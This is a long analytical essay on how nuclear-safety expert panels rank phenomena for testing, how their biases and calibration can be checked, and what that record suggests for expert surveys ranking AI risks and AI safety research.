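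His report includes a case that closely resembles the objection. In a LOCA, hot cladding can swell, and pieces of broken fuel can slide into the swollen part and concentrate heat there. The NRC assessed this "fuel relocation" in 1984 and gave it a low priority. The assessment assumed that water could still cool the core even if the cladding exceeded the 2200 °F limit, which most safety analyses do not assume. The NRC's staff later took no active part in planning a LOCA test at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. According to Meyer, this was partly because they thought the test would focus on fuel relocation, which they saw as a low priority.

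An old and possibly mistaken rank kept the NRC's staff away from a relevant experiment, but that rank did not come from a PIRT, and the 2001 panel helped to correct it. The panel's experimenters rated no phenomenon in tests of whole fuel rods above relocation, and of the phenomena they rated that highly, they knew least about relocation. The NRC's staff then joined the planning at Halden, where other organizations had been preparing the test despite the NRC's lack of interest. The NRC had expected the panel to confirm the LOCA research already under way, but Meyer wrote that the result was "not exactly as expected".

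The table below gives some of the panel's other views, and what Meyer proposed or reported in response.

| The panel's view | The response |
|---|---|
| The choice of cladding alloy was highly important in four of six kinds of separate-effect test | Extend tests at Argonne National Laboratory to two newer alloys |
| Water rewetting very hot cladding was highly important and poorly understood | Improve the plant code, with related tests planned at Pennsylvania State University |
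| Tests of how cladding bends after cooling ranked below tests of sudden cooling | Add the bending tests to the Argonne programme anyway |
| Swelling fuel pellets would not break the cladding during power oscillations | Test this in a Japanese research reactor |

The first two responses follow the ranks, but the third overrides one. The panel had ranked the kinds of test before one member reviewed the history of the US limits on cladding damage. Those limits came mainly from tests in which the researcher Hobson squeezed rings of oxidized cladding to see whether they were still ductile (able to bend without breaking). The panel then added ductility tests to a category it had already ranked fourth, without ranking the list again. Meyer thought the resulting order was wrong, and the NRC considered making the ductility tests its main evidence.

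The fourth response counts most against a strong version of the objection. Early in the power oscillations, while the cladding is still fairly cool, the expanding pellets press against it. The panel did not expect this to break the cladding, and thought that any failure would come later, from overheating. Meyer nevertheless proposed testing this by putting fuel through several short bursts of power. Since nobody expected the rod to fail, the experimenters could use harsher conditions than those in the real accident, and if the rod survived, the result would support the panel. The test would directly examine something the panel considered unimportant, but it was still only a proposal, and its timing depended on the Japanese laboratory's priorities.

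### Who chose the panel

EPRI suggested the industry members of the 2001 panel, and the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested the members from abroad, some of them from agencies already in contact with the NRC. In *High Burnup Fuel Phenomena Identification and Ranking*, a letter he signed as the committee's chairman, Powers recommended drawing on a working group that the committee had formed with France, Germany and Japan. The final panel had a member from each of those countries. An expert unknown to both the industry and the regulator would have had little chance of joining.

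Half of the 22 panel members whom Boyack and colleagues list had ties to the nuclear industry. Eight worked for companies that made reactors or fuel, four of them for Westinghouse or its subsidiary. One came from a company that ran power stations, one came from EPRI, and EPRI sponsored another.

The votes on fuel relocation show that the choice of experts affects the ranks, although a membership list cannot show whether anyone's vote was biased. The experimenters rated relocation high for tests of whole rods, while the analysts rated it fairly low in both of their tables. Meyer attributed the difference to the two groups' views. If the NRC had convened only the analysts, relocation would probably have remained a low priority.

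The Savannah River rule of keeping the highest rank in a dispute would have kept relocation ranked high, because one group rated it high. The rule would not help with a phenomenon that everyone underestimates, which is more likely when the members have similar backgrounds. Widening the panel may help more. Soon after it started, the European project on molten cores opened its table to outside experts to gather more opinions.

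### Members who rank their own research

*Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables* acknowledges that many of the 2001 panel's members were working on how high-burnup fuel behaves in accidents. Some also worked for organizations that might carry out the resulting tests. Toyoshi Fuketa came from the Japanese institute that ran the reactor proposed for the power-burst test, and Wolfgang Wiesenack came from the Halden project. Two members came from Pennsylvania State University, where the rewetting tests were planned.

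The gas-cooled reactor panel of 2007 had a similar overlap, though with government laboratories instead of manufacturers. Ball, Corradini and colleagues (2007) list 11 members. Five, including the chair, worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and four came from other US national laboratories or the French atomic energy agency. None came from a reactor manufacturer. Laboratories that do research for governments can gain from a long list of unanswered questions.

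These overlaps are documented, but there is no record of whether they affected the ratings. The idea that they matter comes from general research on judgement. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), a review of expert judgement in engineering, lists motivational bias as one of four standard forms of bias. An expert may rate their own research topic highly because a high rating could bring in money, or because they chose the topic for its importance. The 2001 panel published only vote totals, so readers cannot compare a member's votes with that member's interests.

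The interests also differed. The advisory committee's *NRC Reactor Fuels Research Program* (1998) said power companies had "large economic incentives" to use fuel for longer. Companies that wanted approval for higher burnup might prefer a panel to find existing data sufficient. On rod ejection, however, the panel rated burnup as highly important when choosing test rods and recommended tests at the burnup of interest. Meyer saw this as reluctance to extrapolate from less heavily used fuel. If the industry's members wanted less testing, the panel did not adopt their view on that question.

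Excluding everyone with a stake in the rankings would remove many of the people who know the subject best. A panel could instead publish each member's ratings beside a list of that member's projects, so that readers could check whether the two are related.

### Familiar evidence

People tend to judge events as more likely if they can easily recall a recent example. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) calls this judgement by availability. A similar effect could lead PIRT panels to favour phenomena they have recently seen in a test, though this is an inference, because panels rate importance rather than probability.

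The 2001 panel's reasons show that earlier experiments influenced its ratings. For rod ejection, members rated the duration of the power burst as highly important because they believed that tests in the French Cabri reactor had shown an effect. For sudden cooling, one member rated the choice of alloy as unimportant because the data showed no significant effect, and this vote brought the importance ratio down to 60. Meyer thought the rating was probably too low, because experimenters had run very few such tests on high-burnup fuel.

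Experts should use existing evidence, and a well-documented effect deserves a high rating. But they go wrong when they treat an untested phenomenon as if tests had found nothing. The alloy vote came close to this mistake. It also shows why publishing reasons is useful, since Meyer could reject the low rating only because the member had explained it. However, readers need some independent knowledge to spot a weak reason, and if the panel never listed a phenomenon, there is no published reason to criticize.

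The panel also missed existing evidence. After it had finished, someone found older reports, one of them from 1992, about E110, a cladding alloy used in Russian reactors. E110 lost its ductility after about 6 per cent of its thickness had oxidized, whereas the US limit was 17 per cent. M5, a cladding that the French manufacturer Framatome had recently introduced in the United States, had the same nominal composition as E110. Early results from Framatome suggested that M5 behaved more like the older US cladding, and nobody could explain the difference. Meyer recommended testing the alloys in one laboratory. The panel may have overlooked E110 because of language, geography or chance more than any bias in judgement. The correction came from a literature search, which costs far less than an experiment.

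Panel members did not always follow common opinion. For example, they did not give a high rating to the speed at which a control rod leaves the core in a rod-ejection accident, although many people thought it was very important. They reasoned that the speed matters little as long as the rod comes out within a few hundred milliseconds, before the fuel has had time to heat up.

Panels used to have a habit of rating poorly understood phenomena as important, which Boyack and colleagues call a "defect". That habit would have partly protected unfamiliar phenomena. Panels now rate knowledge separately, so a phenomenon that looks unimportant only because nobody has studied it can get a low rating for importance. The screening rule will then remove it, however little anyone knows about it.

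### How the question shapes the list

The wording of a scenario can exclude phenomena before anyone rates them. The 2001 PIRT panel wanted to know whether damaged fuel would still be coolable, but neither codes nor experiments could establish when fragments became impossible to cool. It therefore asked whether the cladding would break up, because it reasoned that intact cladding would prevent the worse outcomes. This was cautious in one respect, since cladding can fail without making the core uncoolable. But swollen cladding can impair cooling by blocking the flow of water, even if it does not break into fragments, and the panel's choice of question led it not to emphasize this.

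For the power oscillations, the analysts of single fuel rods concentrated on effects that lead to melting. They rated hydrogen in the cladding as unimportant because it would not affect how the fuel melts. In later discussion, the experts concluded that the cladding would become brittle before either it or the fuel melted. Hydrogen can make cladding brittle, so the analysts might have rated it differently if they had been asked about embrittlement.

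The assumed materials also affected which tests the panel listed. In the rod-ejection scenario, the fuel cladding was Zircaloy-4, an older alloy that can become brittle as it corrodes, and the panel's list of separate-effect tests for that accident covered only strength at low temperature. The experts later recognized that newer, less corroded alloys might survive the first stress and fail at a higher temperature, as cladding does in a LOCA. They agreed to consider high-temperature tests when they discussed LOCAs, so the second scenario filled a gap left by the first, which could not have happened in a project with only one table.

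The Japanese inspection project excluded inspector skill and equipment performance from the start because its aim was to study physical effects. It then compared its list with one from a European inspection network, and the two mostly matched apart from the excluded factors. Comparing lists can reveal omissions with little effort, but only if someone outside the project has compiled a list with a broader scope.

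### Group pressure and fatigue

Group pressure is harder to document because a report can record that a member changed a rating, but not whether the member was persuaded or deferred to a senior colleague. The 2001 analysts' many unanimous votes could reflect either agreement or pressure, but other votes show that pressure to conform was not overwhelming. The two working groups kept their different views of fuel relocation, and one member voted against the others on the alloy.

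Fatigue may also affect the rankings, but PIRTs do not measure it. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* lists it among the possible problems in expert elicitation, and the 2001 panel had 263 entries to consider for LOCAs alone. Tired members might repeat the previous rating or abstain, and either could keep a phenomenon off the final list. A panel could check for this by giving half its members the list in reverse order and comparing the two groups' ratings.

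### What critics have claimed

Published critics make narrower claims than the full objection. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues call the differences between panels' lists a "serious issue" and say that ranking by importance alone is "necessary but not adequate" for analysing uncertainty, but they do not claim that PIRTs bias the choice of tests. Meyer criticizes particular ranks, including the "wrong relative priority" of the ductility tests, but still used the tables to plan research. Larkins came closest to the objection when he worried about how ranks influence later decisions, although he was talking about a ranking of whole research programmes.

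The argument that a low rank leads to a missing test, which then leads to another low rank, therefore combines observations from several sources. The evidence for the separate steps is fairly good, but there is much less evidence about how often the full cycle occurs. The fuel relocation case came closest, but it ended when a new panel disagreed with the old assessment.

### Evidence from outside the ranking

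Tests of whole systems can expose effects that no panel ranked, because the physics in the test does not depend on the rankings. Boyack and colleagues recommend using heavily used rods in such tests partly so that experimenters can discover phenomena "not yet recognized". Concern about high-burnup fuel grew after results from another country's reactor. NRC's *Issue 170 fuel damage criteria high burnup fuel* reports that the agency's research office had to request data from the French tests at Cabri while it was reassessing its damage limits. In 1994, five years before the panel first met, the agency told power companies about data that challenged one of those limits.

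But a whole-system test can reveal only phenomena that occur under its conditions. When US regulators set their original LOCA limits, they were reluctant to rely on whole-rod tests alone because they could not be sure that the test clamps held a rod the way its supports and neighbouring rods would in a reactor. Surprising results are also easy to dismiss. One Cabri rod failed at an unusually low energy, and Meyer expected the NRC to disregard the result as atypical. There was evidence that the rod's preparation had made it brittle, but other experts disputed this, and Meyer wanted a couple more tests before setting the result aside.

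Later researchers can also revise a table. In *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table for Thermal-Hydraulic Phenomena During a Small-Break LOCA*, Griffiths (2014) re-examined another institute's table and proposed several changes based on the physical mechanisms involved. The NRC has since commissioned new tables on how high-burnup fuel fragments, moves and escapes from its cladding. Revision works well when new evidence or a better argument draws attention to a phenomenon, but an untested phenomenon may never get that attention.

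Defenders of PIRTs are right that testing every phenomenon would be too expensive. In the example with 100 phenomena, a laboratory would have to test 33 of the 76 low-ranked ones for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four misses, which is more tests than it ran on the whole high-ranked list. But it should still test some low-ranked phenomena, and using the knowledge ratings to choose them can improve its chances. Suppose the panel had rated 20 of the 76 as poorly understood, and 3 of the 4 misses were among them. Testing 10 of those 20 at random would give about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. This gain depends on the panel knowing where its knowledge is weak, so the laboratory should save a few tests for phenomena the panel rated both unimportant and well understood.

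## How ranking panels compare with expert methods that have been scored

A test can show that a panel was wrong only if some result would contradict its rating. Suppose a panel rates steam binding "high importance, partially known", and experimenters later find that it raises the peak cladding temperature by 40 °C. Because the panel never said how many degrees count as "high", this result can be read as either supporting or contradicting the importance rating. The knowledge rating is even harder to refute, because "partially known" is consistent with both expected and surprising results.

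The panel could fix this by stating in advance what it expects a particular rig to show and defining "high" as anything above 30 °C. Each member could also give a range that they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the result, such as 30 to 110 °C. This needs no definition of "high", and it provides some of the same information as the knowledge rating, because an expert who understands steam binding well should be able to give a narrow range that still contains the result.

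### Ten intervals, six hits

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) explains that experts are well calibrated if their intervals contain the true value as often as they claim. A good 90 per cent interval should miss one time in ten, so one miss proves little and an analyst has to check many intervals.

Suppose an expert gives ten 90 per cent intervals and six of them contain the true value. If the questions are independent, the chance that a well-calibrated expert would capture exactly k of the ten is

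C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from ten. Adding this up for k from 0 to 6 gives about 1.3 per cent, so the expert is probably overconfident. But a well-calibrated expert would capture eight or fewer about 26 per cent of the time, so eight hits would have told the analyst very little. Ten questions are enough to expose only large faults.

### Cooke's classical model

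The statistician Roger Cooke's "classical model" uses questions like these to decide how much weight to give each expert. Experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the usual procedure. For each question, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values.

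If s is the share of true values that fell in a bin, p is the share that should have, and N is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p),

where Σ means adding up over the four bins. T is zero if the shares match perfectly. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, which comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table below gives the scores of three hypothetical experts who each answered ten questions.

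| Expert | Truth below the low value | Between low value and median | Between median and high value | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.008 |

B and C each captured six true values, but C scores much lower because all of C's misses were underestimates. B's score is higher than the 1.3 per cent from counting hits, partly because an even split around the median also raises the score and partly because the chi-squared distribution is only a rough approximation with so few questions.

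An expert could achieve good calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For one question, this is Σ p ln(p ÷ r), where r is the fraction of a common background range that each bin covers. If that range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. The analyst averages this score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. If A always gave the wide answers and C the narrow ones, A would still get 94 per cent of their combined weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions.

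Most experts do badly on these questions. Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies, which had a median of ten seed questions, and 75 per cent of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications from 2006 to early 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. None of the ranking panels discussed so far reported a check of this kind, so nobody knows whether their members would have done better.

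Experts' credentials are a poor substitute for testing their accuracy. In a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which specialists in several fields rated one another's ability and then answered factual questions from their own field. Those rated highest were no more accurate than the rest. Weather forecasters do well because they often make similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Experts on reactor accidents get hardly any such feedback.

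Low scores can also make experts look worse than they are. The calculation treats the seed questions as independent, but if all ten are measurements from one test rig that ran unexpectedly hot, every expert may err in the same direction for that one reason. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the questions in all 45 studies carried half the information they appear to, the share of experts scoring below 0.05 would fall from 75 to 53 per cent. Nuclear panels would be prone to this problem because few rigs can reproduce accident conditions.

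### Whether weighting by score helps

On the seed questions themselves, performance weights almost always scored higher than equal weights. They did so in 44 of the 45 cases that Cooke and Goossens compared, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), and in 32 of the 33 later studies in Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). But the 2022 paper points out that the comparison of the 45 cases favoured performance weights, because the analysts judged the winner with the same formula and the same questions that they had used to set those weights.

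Decision-makers need to know whether the advantage carries over to new questions. Clemen (2008) raised this as one of two doubts in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. In his reply, Cooke (2008) called it the most important issue and described Clemen as believing that there was no significant difference outside the seed questions. Real studies can rarely settle it directly, because the true answers to the questions of interest seldom become known. Analysts therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the result on the others. The median study has ten seed questions, so this split leaves either few for distinguishing between the experts or few for the test. Cooke wrote in *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, published in Resources, that he and Colson had demonstrated out-of-sample validity for the studies after 2006. Cooke invented the model, so confirmation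 from people with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

Simulations avoid the shortage of questions with known answers. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident, weighted them by their performance on 20 seed questions and tested them on 40 new ones. Without a cut-off, Cooke's weights reduced the error by 16 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. With the optimized cut-off, the error ranged from 6 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher than with equal weights, because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts. Real experts may behave differently, but the results suggest that a panel should be cautious about discarding most of its members because of a short test. Equal weights also avoid the uncertainty in calculated weights, an advantage that Williams and colleagues credit to Bolger and Rowe.

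Clemen also questioned whether the model rewards experts for reporting what they really believe. Critics have shown that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, so an expert can sometimes expect to score better by misreporting. For example, an expert could make nine intervals very wide and the tenth very narrow, and so capture the expected nine of the ten true values.

### How often pipes break

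Experts completing a PIRT assume the accident happens, but the NRC also needed to know how often it would happen, because it was considering basing its cooling rules on a smaller pipe break. Large breaks are too rare for statistics, so for the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), its staff and contractors asked twelve experts for numbers. The experts estimated the ratio of each type of failure to a well-defined base case, giving a middle value and 5 and 95 per cent bounds. Each expert then explained their answers to a team of interviewers in a day-long session, and could revise them after the whole panel met.

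The training included a quiz about how many American men were 65 or older and how common various illnesses were among men of different ages. Between 15 and 17 people answered each part, including some of the organizers. Their 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 82, 61, 72 and 71 per cent of the time on the four parts. Brothers (2005) pointed out in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report* that these results don't prove the experts were overconfident about pipes, because they know far more about pipes than about illnesses such as cataracts. The NRC compromised by widening only the ranges of panelists whose ranges were relatively narrow.

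The panelists largely agreed about the physics. Almost all considered welds likely places for failure, and most thought a small pipe was more likely to break completely than a large pipe was to develop a hole of the same size. But their frequency estimates differed by up to several orders of magnitude. If they had filled in a PIRT instead, they might have given similar letter rankings and appeared to agree.

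The table below gives some of the group's estimates for pressurized water reactors, in breaks per reactor per year.

| Size of break | 5% bound | Median | 95% bound | 95% bound ÷ 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over ½ inch (1.3 cm) | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 33 |
| Over 7 inches (18 cm) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 440 |
| Over 31 inches (79 cm) | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,300 |

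Each figure is an average of the panelists' own figures, so these ranges reflect how unsure a typical panelist was. They don't include the disagreement between panelists, which made the confidence intervals for some group estimates up to three orders of magnitude wide.

The group estimates depended more on how the analysts averaged the answers than on any other choice they tested. They used the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. Brothers gives an example in which five experts put a frequency at about one in a million and a sixth puts it at one in 10,000. The geometric mean is 2.25 in a million, close to the majority, but the ordinary average is 17.5 in a million. Brothers reviewed a draft for the NRC and found the process sound and the geometric mean reasonable, though he thought every rule for combining answers was a compromise that required judgement.

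His preference for the geometric mean makes sense if the sixth expert is wrong. If that expert is right, the geometric mean is too low by a factor of 44, and the ordinary average by a factor of about 6. The Savannah River panels kept the highest rank in an unresolved dispute, a rule that would have favoured the outlier's estimate. Scores on seed questions might have helped the NRC decide how seriously to take such an expert, but the NRC did not use them for weighting. It declined to recommend one set of estimates for all purposes.

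Operating experience provides a partial check on the panel's estimates for the smallest breaks. For boiling water reactors, the mean estimate was less than 20 per cent above the observed rate. For pressurized water reactors, excluding steam generator tube ruptures, it was about five times the observed rate, which the NRC attributes to the panelists' concern about a type of cracking in small components. Many panelists started their estimates from operating experience, which weakens the close match for boiling water reactors as evidence of accuracy. The intervals for the largest breaks are precise enough to score in principle, but they will never be scored, because at the median estimate a fleet of 300 reactors would have one such break about every three million years.

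### Several teams, one method

Two panels may disagree because of their members or their methods. To separate these causes, Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, compared nine teams of analysts who estimated how likely a control-room crew was to fail at particular tasks during an accident. Four methods had two teams each, and the ninth team used a hybrid. Crews from a US power station then faced the same accidents in its training simulator.

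All four crews failed the hardest task, which arose when the plant lost cooling to its main pumps and their seals. Three of the four failed the next hardest, and none failed the two easier ones. Most of the methods ranked the tasks correctly, apart from some errors in the order of the two hardest. This is encouraging, but four tasks are a coarse test, since a random ranking would put the two hardest on top one time in six.

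The probabilities were less consistent than the ranks. Teams that used the same method typically differed by up to a factor of ten. One larger gap arose because a team had misunderstood the definition of the task, much as a Savannah River panel had misunderstood its scale. Every team identified the easiest task, but their estimates of how often crews would fail it varied widely. Many also underestimated how often crews would fail the hardest one. The simulator results could not show which estimates were right for the easier tasks, because even if crews failed one of them 10 per cent of the time, four crews in a row would succeed 66 per cent of the time.

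Liao and colleagues concluded that much of the variation between teams using the same method came from decisions that its instructions left open, such as how finely to divide a task and when to assume that a crew would notice and correct an error. PIRT panels make similar choices when they split or merge phenomena. Clearer instructions should therefore reduce some of the disagreement between panels, but nobody can say how much until several panels have used the same instructions on the same accident.

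Failure mode and effects analysis is a closer parallel to a PIRT. A team lists the ways a process could go wrong and scores each for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. Shebl and colleagues (2009) had two hospital teams analyse the same process separately. The two lists overlapped only slightly, so much of the disagreement arose before scoring, as it did with the LOCA tables. The teams also set different priorities.

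### What a PIRT could borrow

The easiest improvement is to ask panel members for predictions about phenomena that a laboratory is about to test. Asking for three values for each of the 263 entries in the 2001 fuel tables would require 789 numbers from each member, which is unrealistic. Twenty entries would require only 60, and tests the laboratory was already paying for would provide the results. Those twenty should include some phenomena with low ranks.

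Seed questions take more work. Goossens, Cooke and colleagues report in *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft* that full studies have taken between a few hours and a week of each expert's time, and between a month and a year of work in total. The bigger obstacle for a PIRT may be finding questions whose answers the members don't already know, since some of them ran the experiments. Unpublished results from several rigs would be the best source. Even then, ten or twenty questions are better for warning a panel that its members are overconfident than for deciding whose judgements to ignore.

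Individual interviews like those about pipe breaks would have taken 22 days for the 2001 panel, so they suit small panels or a few disputed phenomena. Asking members to record their ratings before any discussion takes much less time. The panel can then combine those ratings in two or three ways with almost no extra work, and mark every phenomenon whose place on the final list depends on the method used. Adding a second panel with the same instructions roughly doubles the cost, but that panel could rank a single component to limit the expense.

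Some experts will refuse to give numbers. Goossens and colleagues describe a study of landfill sites in which specialists were reluctant to estimate how often parts would fail because they had too little field evidence. The analysts instead asked them to compare failures in pairs, which gave a ranking but no measure of uncertainty. The specialists' reluctance was reasonable. A panel that faces it should publish the reason beside the ranks, because otherwise readers may think the experts know more than they do.

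Analysts cannot score every part of a PIRT. No experiment can test the percentages on the knowledge scales, although analysts can score experts' intervals for the next measurement instead. They can also score predictions about small rigs, but a high score is only indirect evidence about a full-sized reactor. They cannot score a panel on a phenomenon it never listed, because there is no rating to compare with the result.

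## What the nuclear record implies for expert rankings of AI risks

There appears to be no published PIRT for an AI system, although the NRC describes the process broadly enough to cover software. Researchers have borrowed other nuclear tools for AI instead. For example, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) reworks a method in which analysts trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each chain is.

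Experts have also ranked AI risks and safety research, and some of these exercises are similar enough to a PIRT to compare with one. The nuclear studies did not test anything about AI, so any lessons about AI drawn from them are inferences, some stronger than others.

### Two rankings and one set of estimates

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues ranked 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. For importance, respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic impact. For tractability, they used the same scale to rate how far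 they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score out of 25. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ranked the risks themselves. They ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only those of the 24 risks they claimed to know about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or a loss of more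 than $100 billion. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

The table below gives the five risks with the highest average severity if nothing changes.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, with 95% interval | Chance with precautions | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
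| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |

The average severities are so close that the order within the top five means very little. Which risks make the list also depends on the measure. If Saeri and colleagues had ranked the risks by the chance of catastrophe, AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals), at about 17 per cent, would have replaced false information. With precautions, environmental harm and inequality both have a higher chance of catastrophe than competitive dynamics.

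Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked a much narrower question. In their scenario, which came from the research organisation SaferAI, criminals have used targeted emails to get into a large company's systems. Cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that the criminals would then succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. Only the model's ability varied, and the experts judged it from the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. The study was meant to show how test results could feed into estimates of harm, and it did not produce a ranking. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller version for risk models with tens of such estimates, each made at five levels of AI capability, and cites the nuclear industry's use of expert judgement as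 a precedent.

### What the experts were judging

Both rankings use a threshold for harm, which is something like a figure of merit. O'Brien and colleagues compare their threshold to the numerical safety goals that the US nuclear regulator set in 1986. But a nuclear figure of merit such as peak cladding temperature is a single quantity, while each threshold combines deaths with money, and the two rankings combine them very differently.

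The research survey equates 100 deaths with $10 billion, or $100 million per death. The Delphi study equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, so a dollar counts a thousand times as much relative to a death as it does in the survey. Two panels with identical beliefs about AI could rank financial fraud and engineered diseases in opposite orders just because they used different thresholds.

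Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms on their scale may not be equivalent. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and to democracy. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a $50 billion loss fits neither category.

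Experts who rated the same risk may have had different kinds of harm in mind, much as the high-burnup fuel panel nominally had one figure of merit but used several in practice. This is an inference from the reactor panel, though Saeri and colleagues raise the same possibility. Researchers could check by asking each expert which kind of harm they meant.

The scale can also make a risk look unimportant. It did not cover harm to AI systems, so experts struggled to rate the risk to AI welfare. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading that risk's low ratings as a judgement that it does not matter. The high-burnup fuel panel had a similar problem when its question about broken cladding drew attention away from blocked cooling channels.

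In the research survey, asking whether respondents "agree" can measure their confidence rather than how much they expect an area to reduce harm. A researcher who is certain that an area would make a modest but significant difference should choose "strongly agree". Another, who sees a 30 per cent chance that it would remove most of the danger, might choose "neutral". The second researcher could easily expect a larger reduction in harm but would give the area a lower score.

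PIRT panels also fix the plant and the accident before they rate anything, and neither AI ranking did the equivalent. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons and one person misusing a commercial chatbot. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under that category or under dangerous capabilities. The precautions in the second scenario were deliberately vague, so experts may have imagined different policies. The Savannah River panels disagreed partly because they divided the physics differently, and broad, overlapping categories probably cause similar disagreement in the AI rankings.

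Adding the risks together is also misleading because they overlap. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If these 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that the researchers warned against combining the figures in this way.

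### Two groups with the same question

No second panel ranked either list. The Delphi study allows a partial comparison, because all the experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had rated them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts, about twice the 12.5 per cent expected if everyone picked three at random. Overreliance on AI came 8th among these concerns but 20th by severity. This comparison does not show how far two panels would agree, because the same people were answering a different question.

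The SaferAI pilot came closer to the Savannah River design, though only because its organisers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions small. Both groups received the same material and the same starting point, a 25 per cent chance of success without AI. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with their group, and then gave a final one. Twenty experts were invited, but some dropped out and Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misread the question, which left five for the hardest exercises.

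| Hardest exercise the AI can solve | Group | Before discussion (%) | After discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping from a restricted Python program | A | 55, 40, 60 | 60, 55, 60 |
| Escaping from a restricted Python program | B | 35, 32 | 33, 33 |
| Getting past a web firewall | A | 65, 70, 75 | 70, 70, 75 |
| Getting past a web firewall | B | 37, 38 | 38, 38 |

In the firewall exercise, group A thought AI would raise the criminals' chance of success by about 47 percentage points, and group B thought 13. The five final answers average 58 per cent, but none was within ten points of that. A reader who saw only the average would miss the disagreement, just as a single letter ranking in a PIRT can hide a split vote.

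Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but not between the groups. For the Python exercise, the gap between the group averages grew from 18 points to 25, mainly because one member of group A moved from 40 to 55. If either group had met alone, it would have seemed to reach a fairly firm consensus. Five people are far too few to show how often this happens, but the result is consistent with the concern that agreement within a nuclear panel may be a poor guide to what a second panel would conclude.

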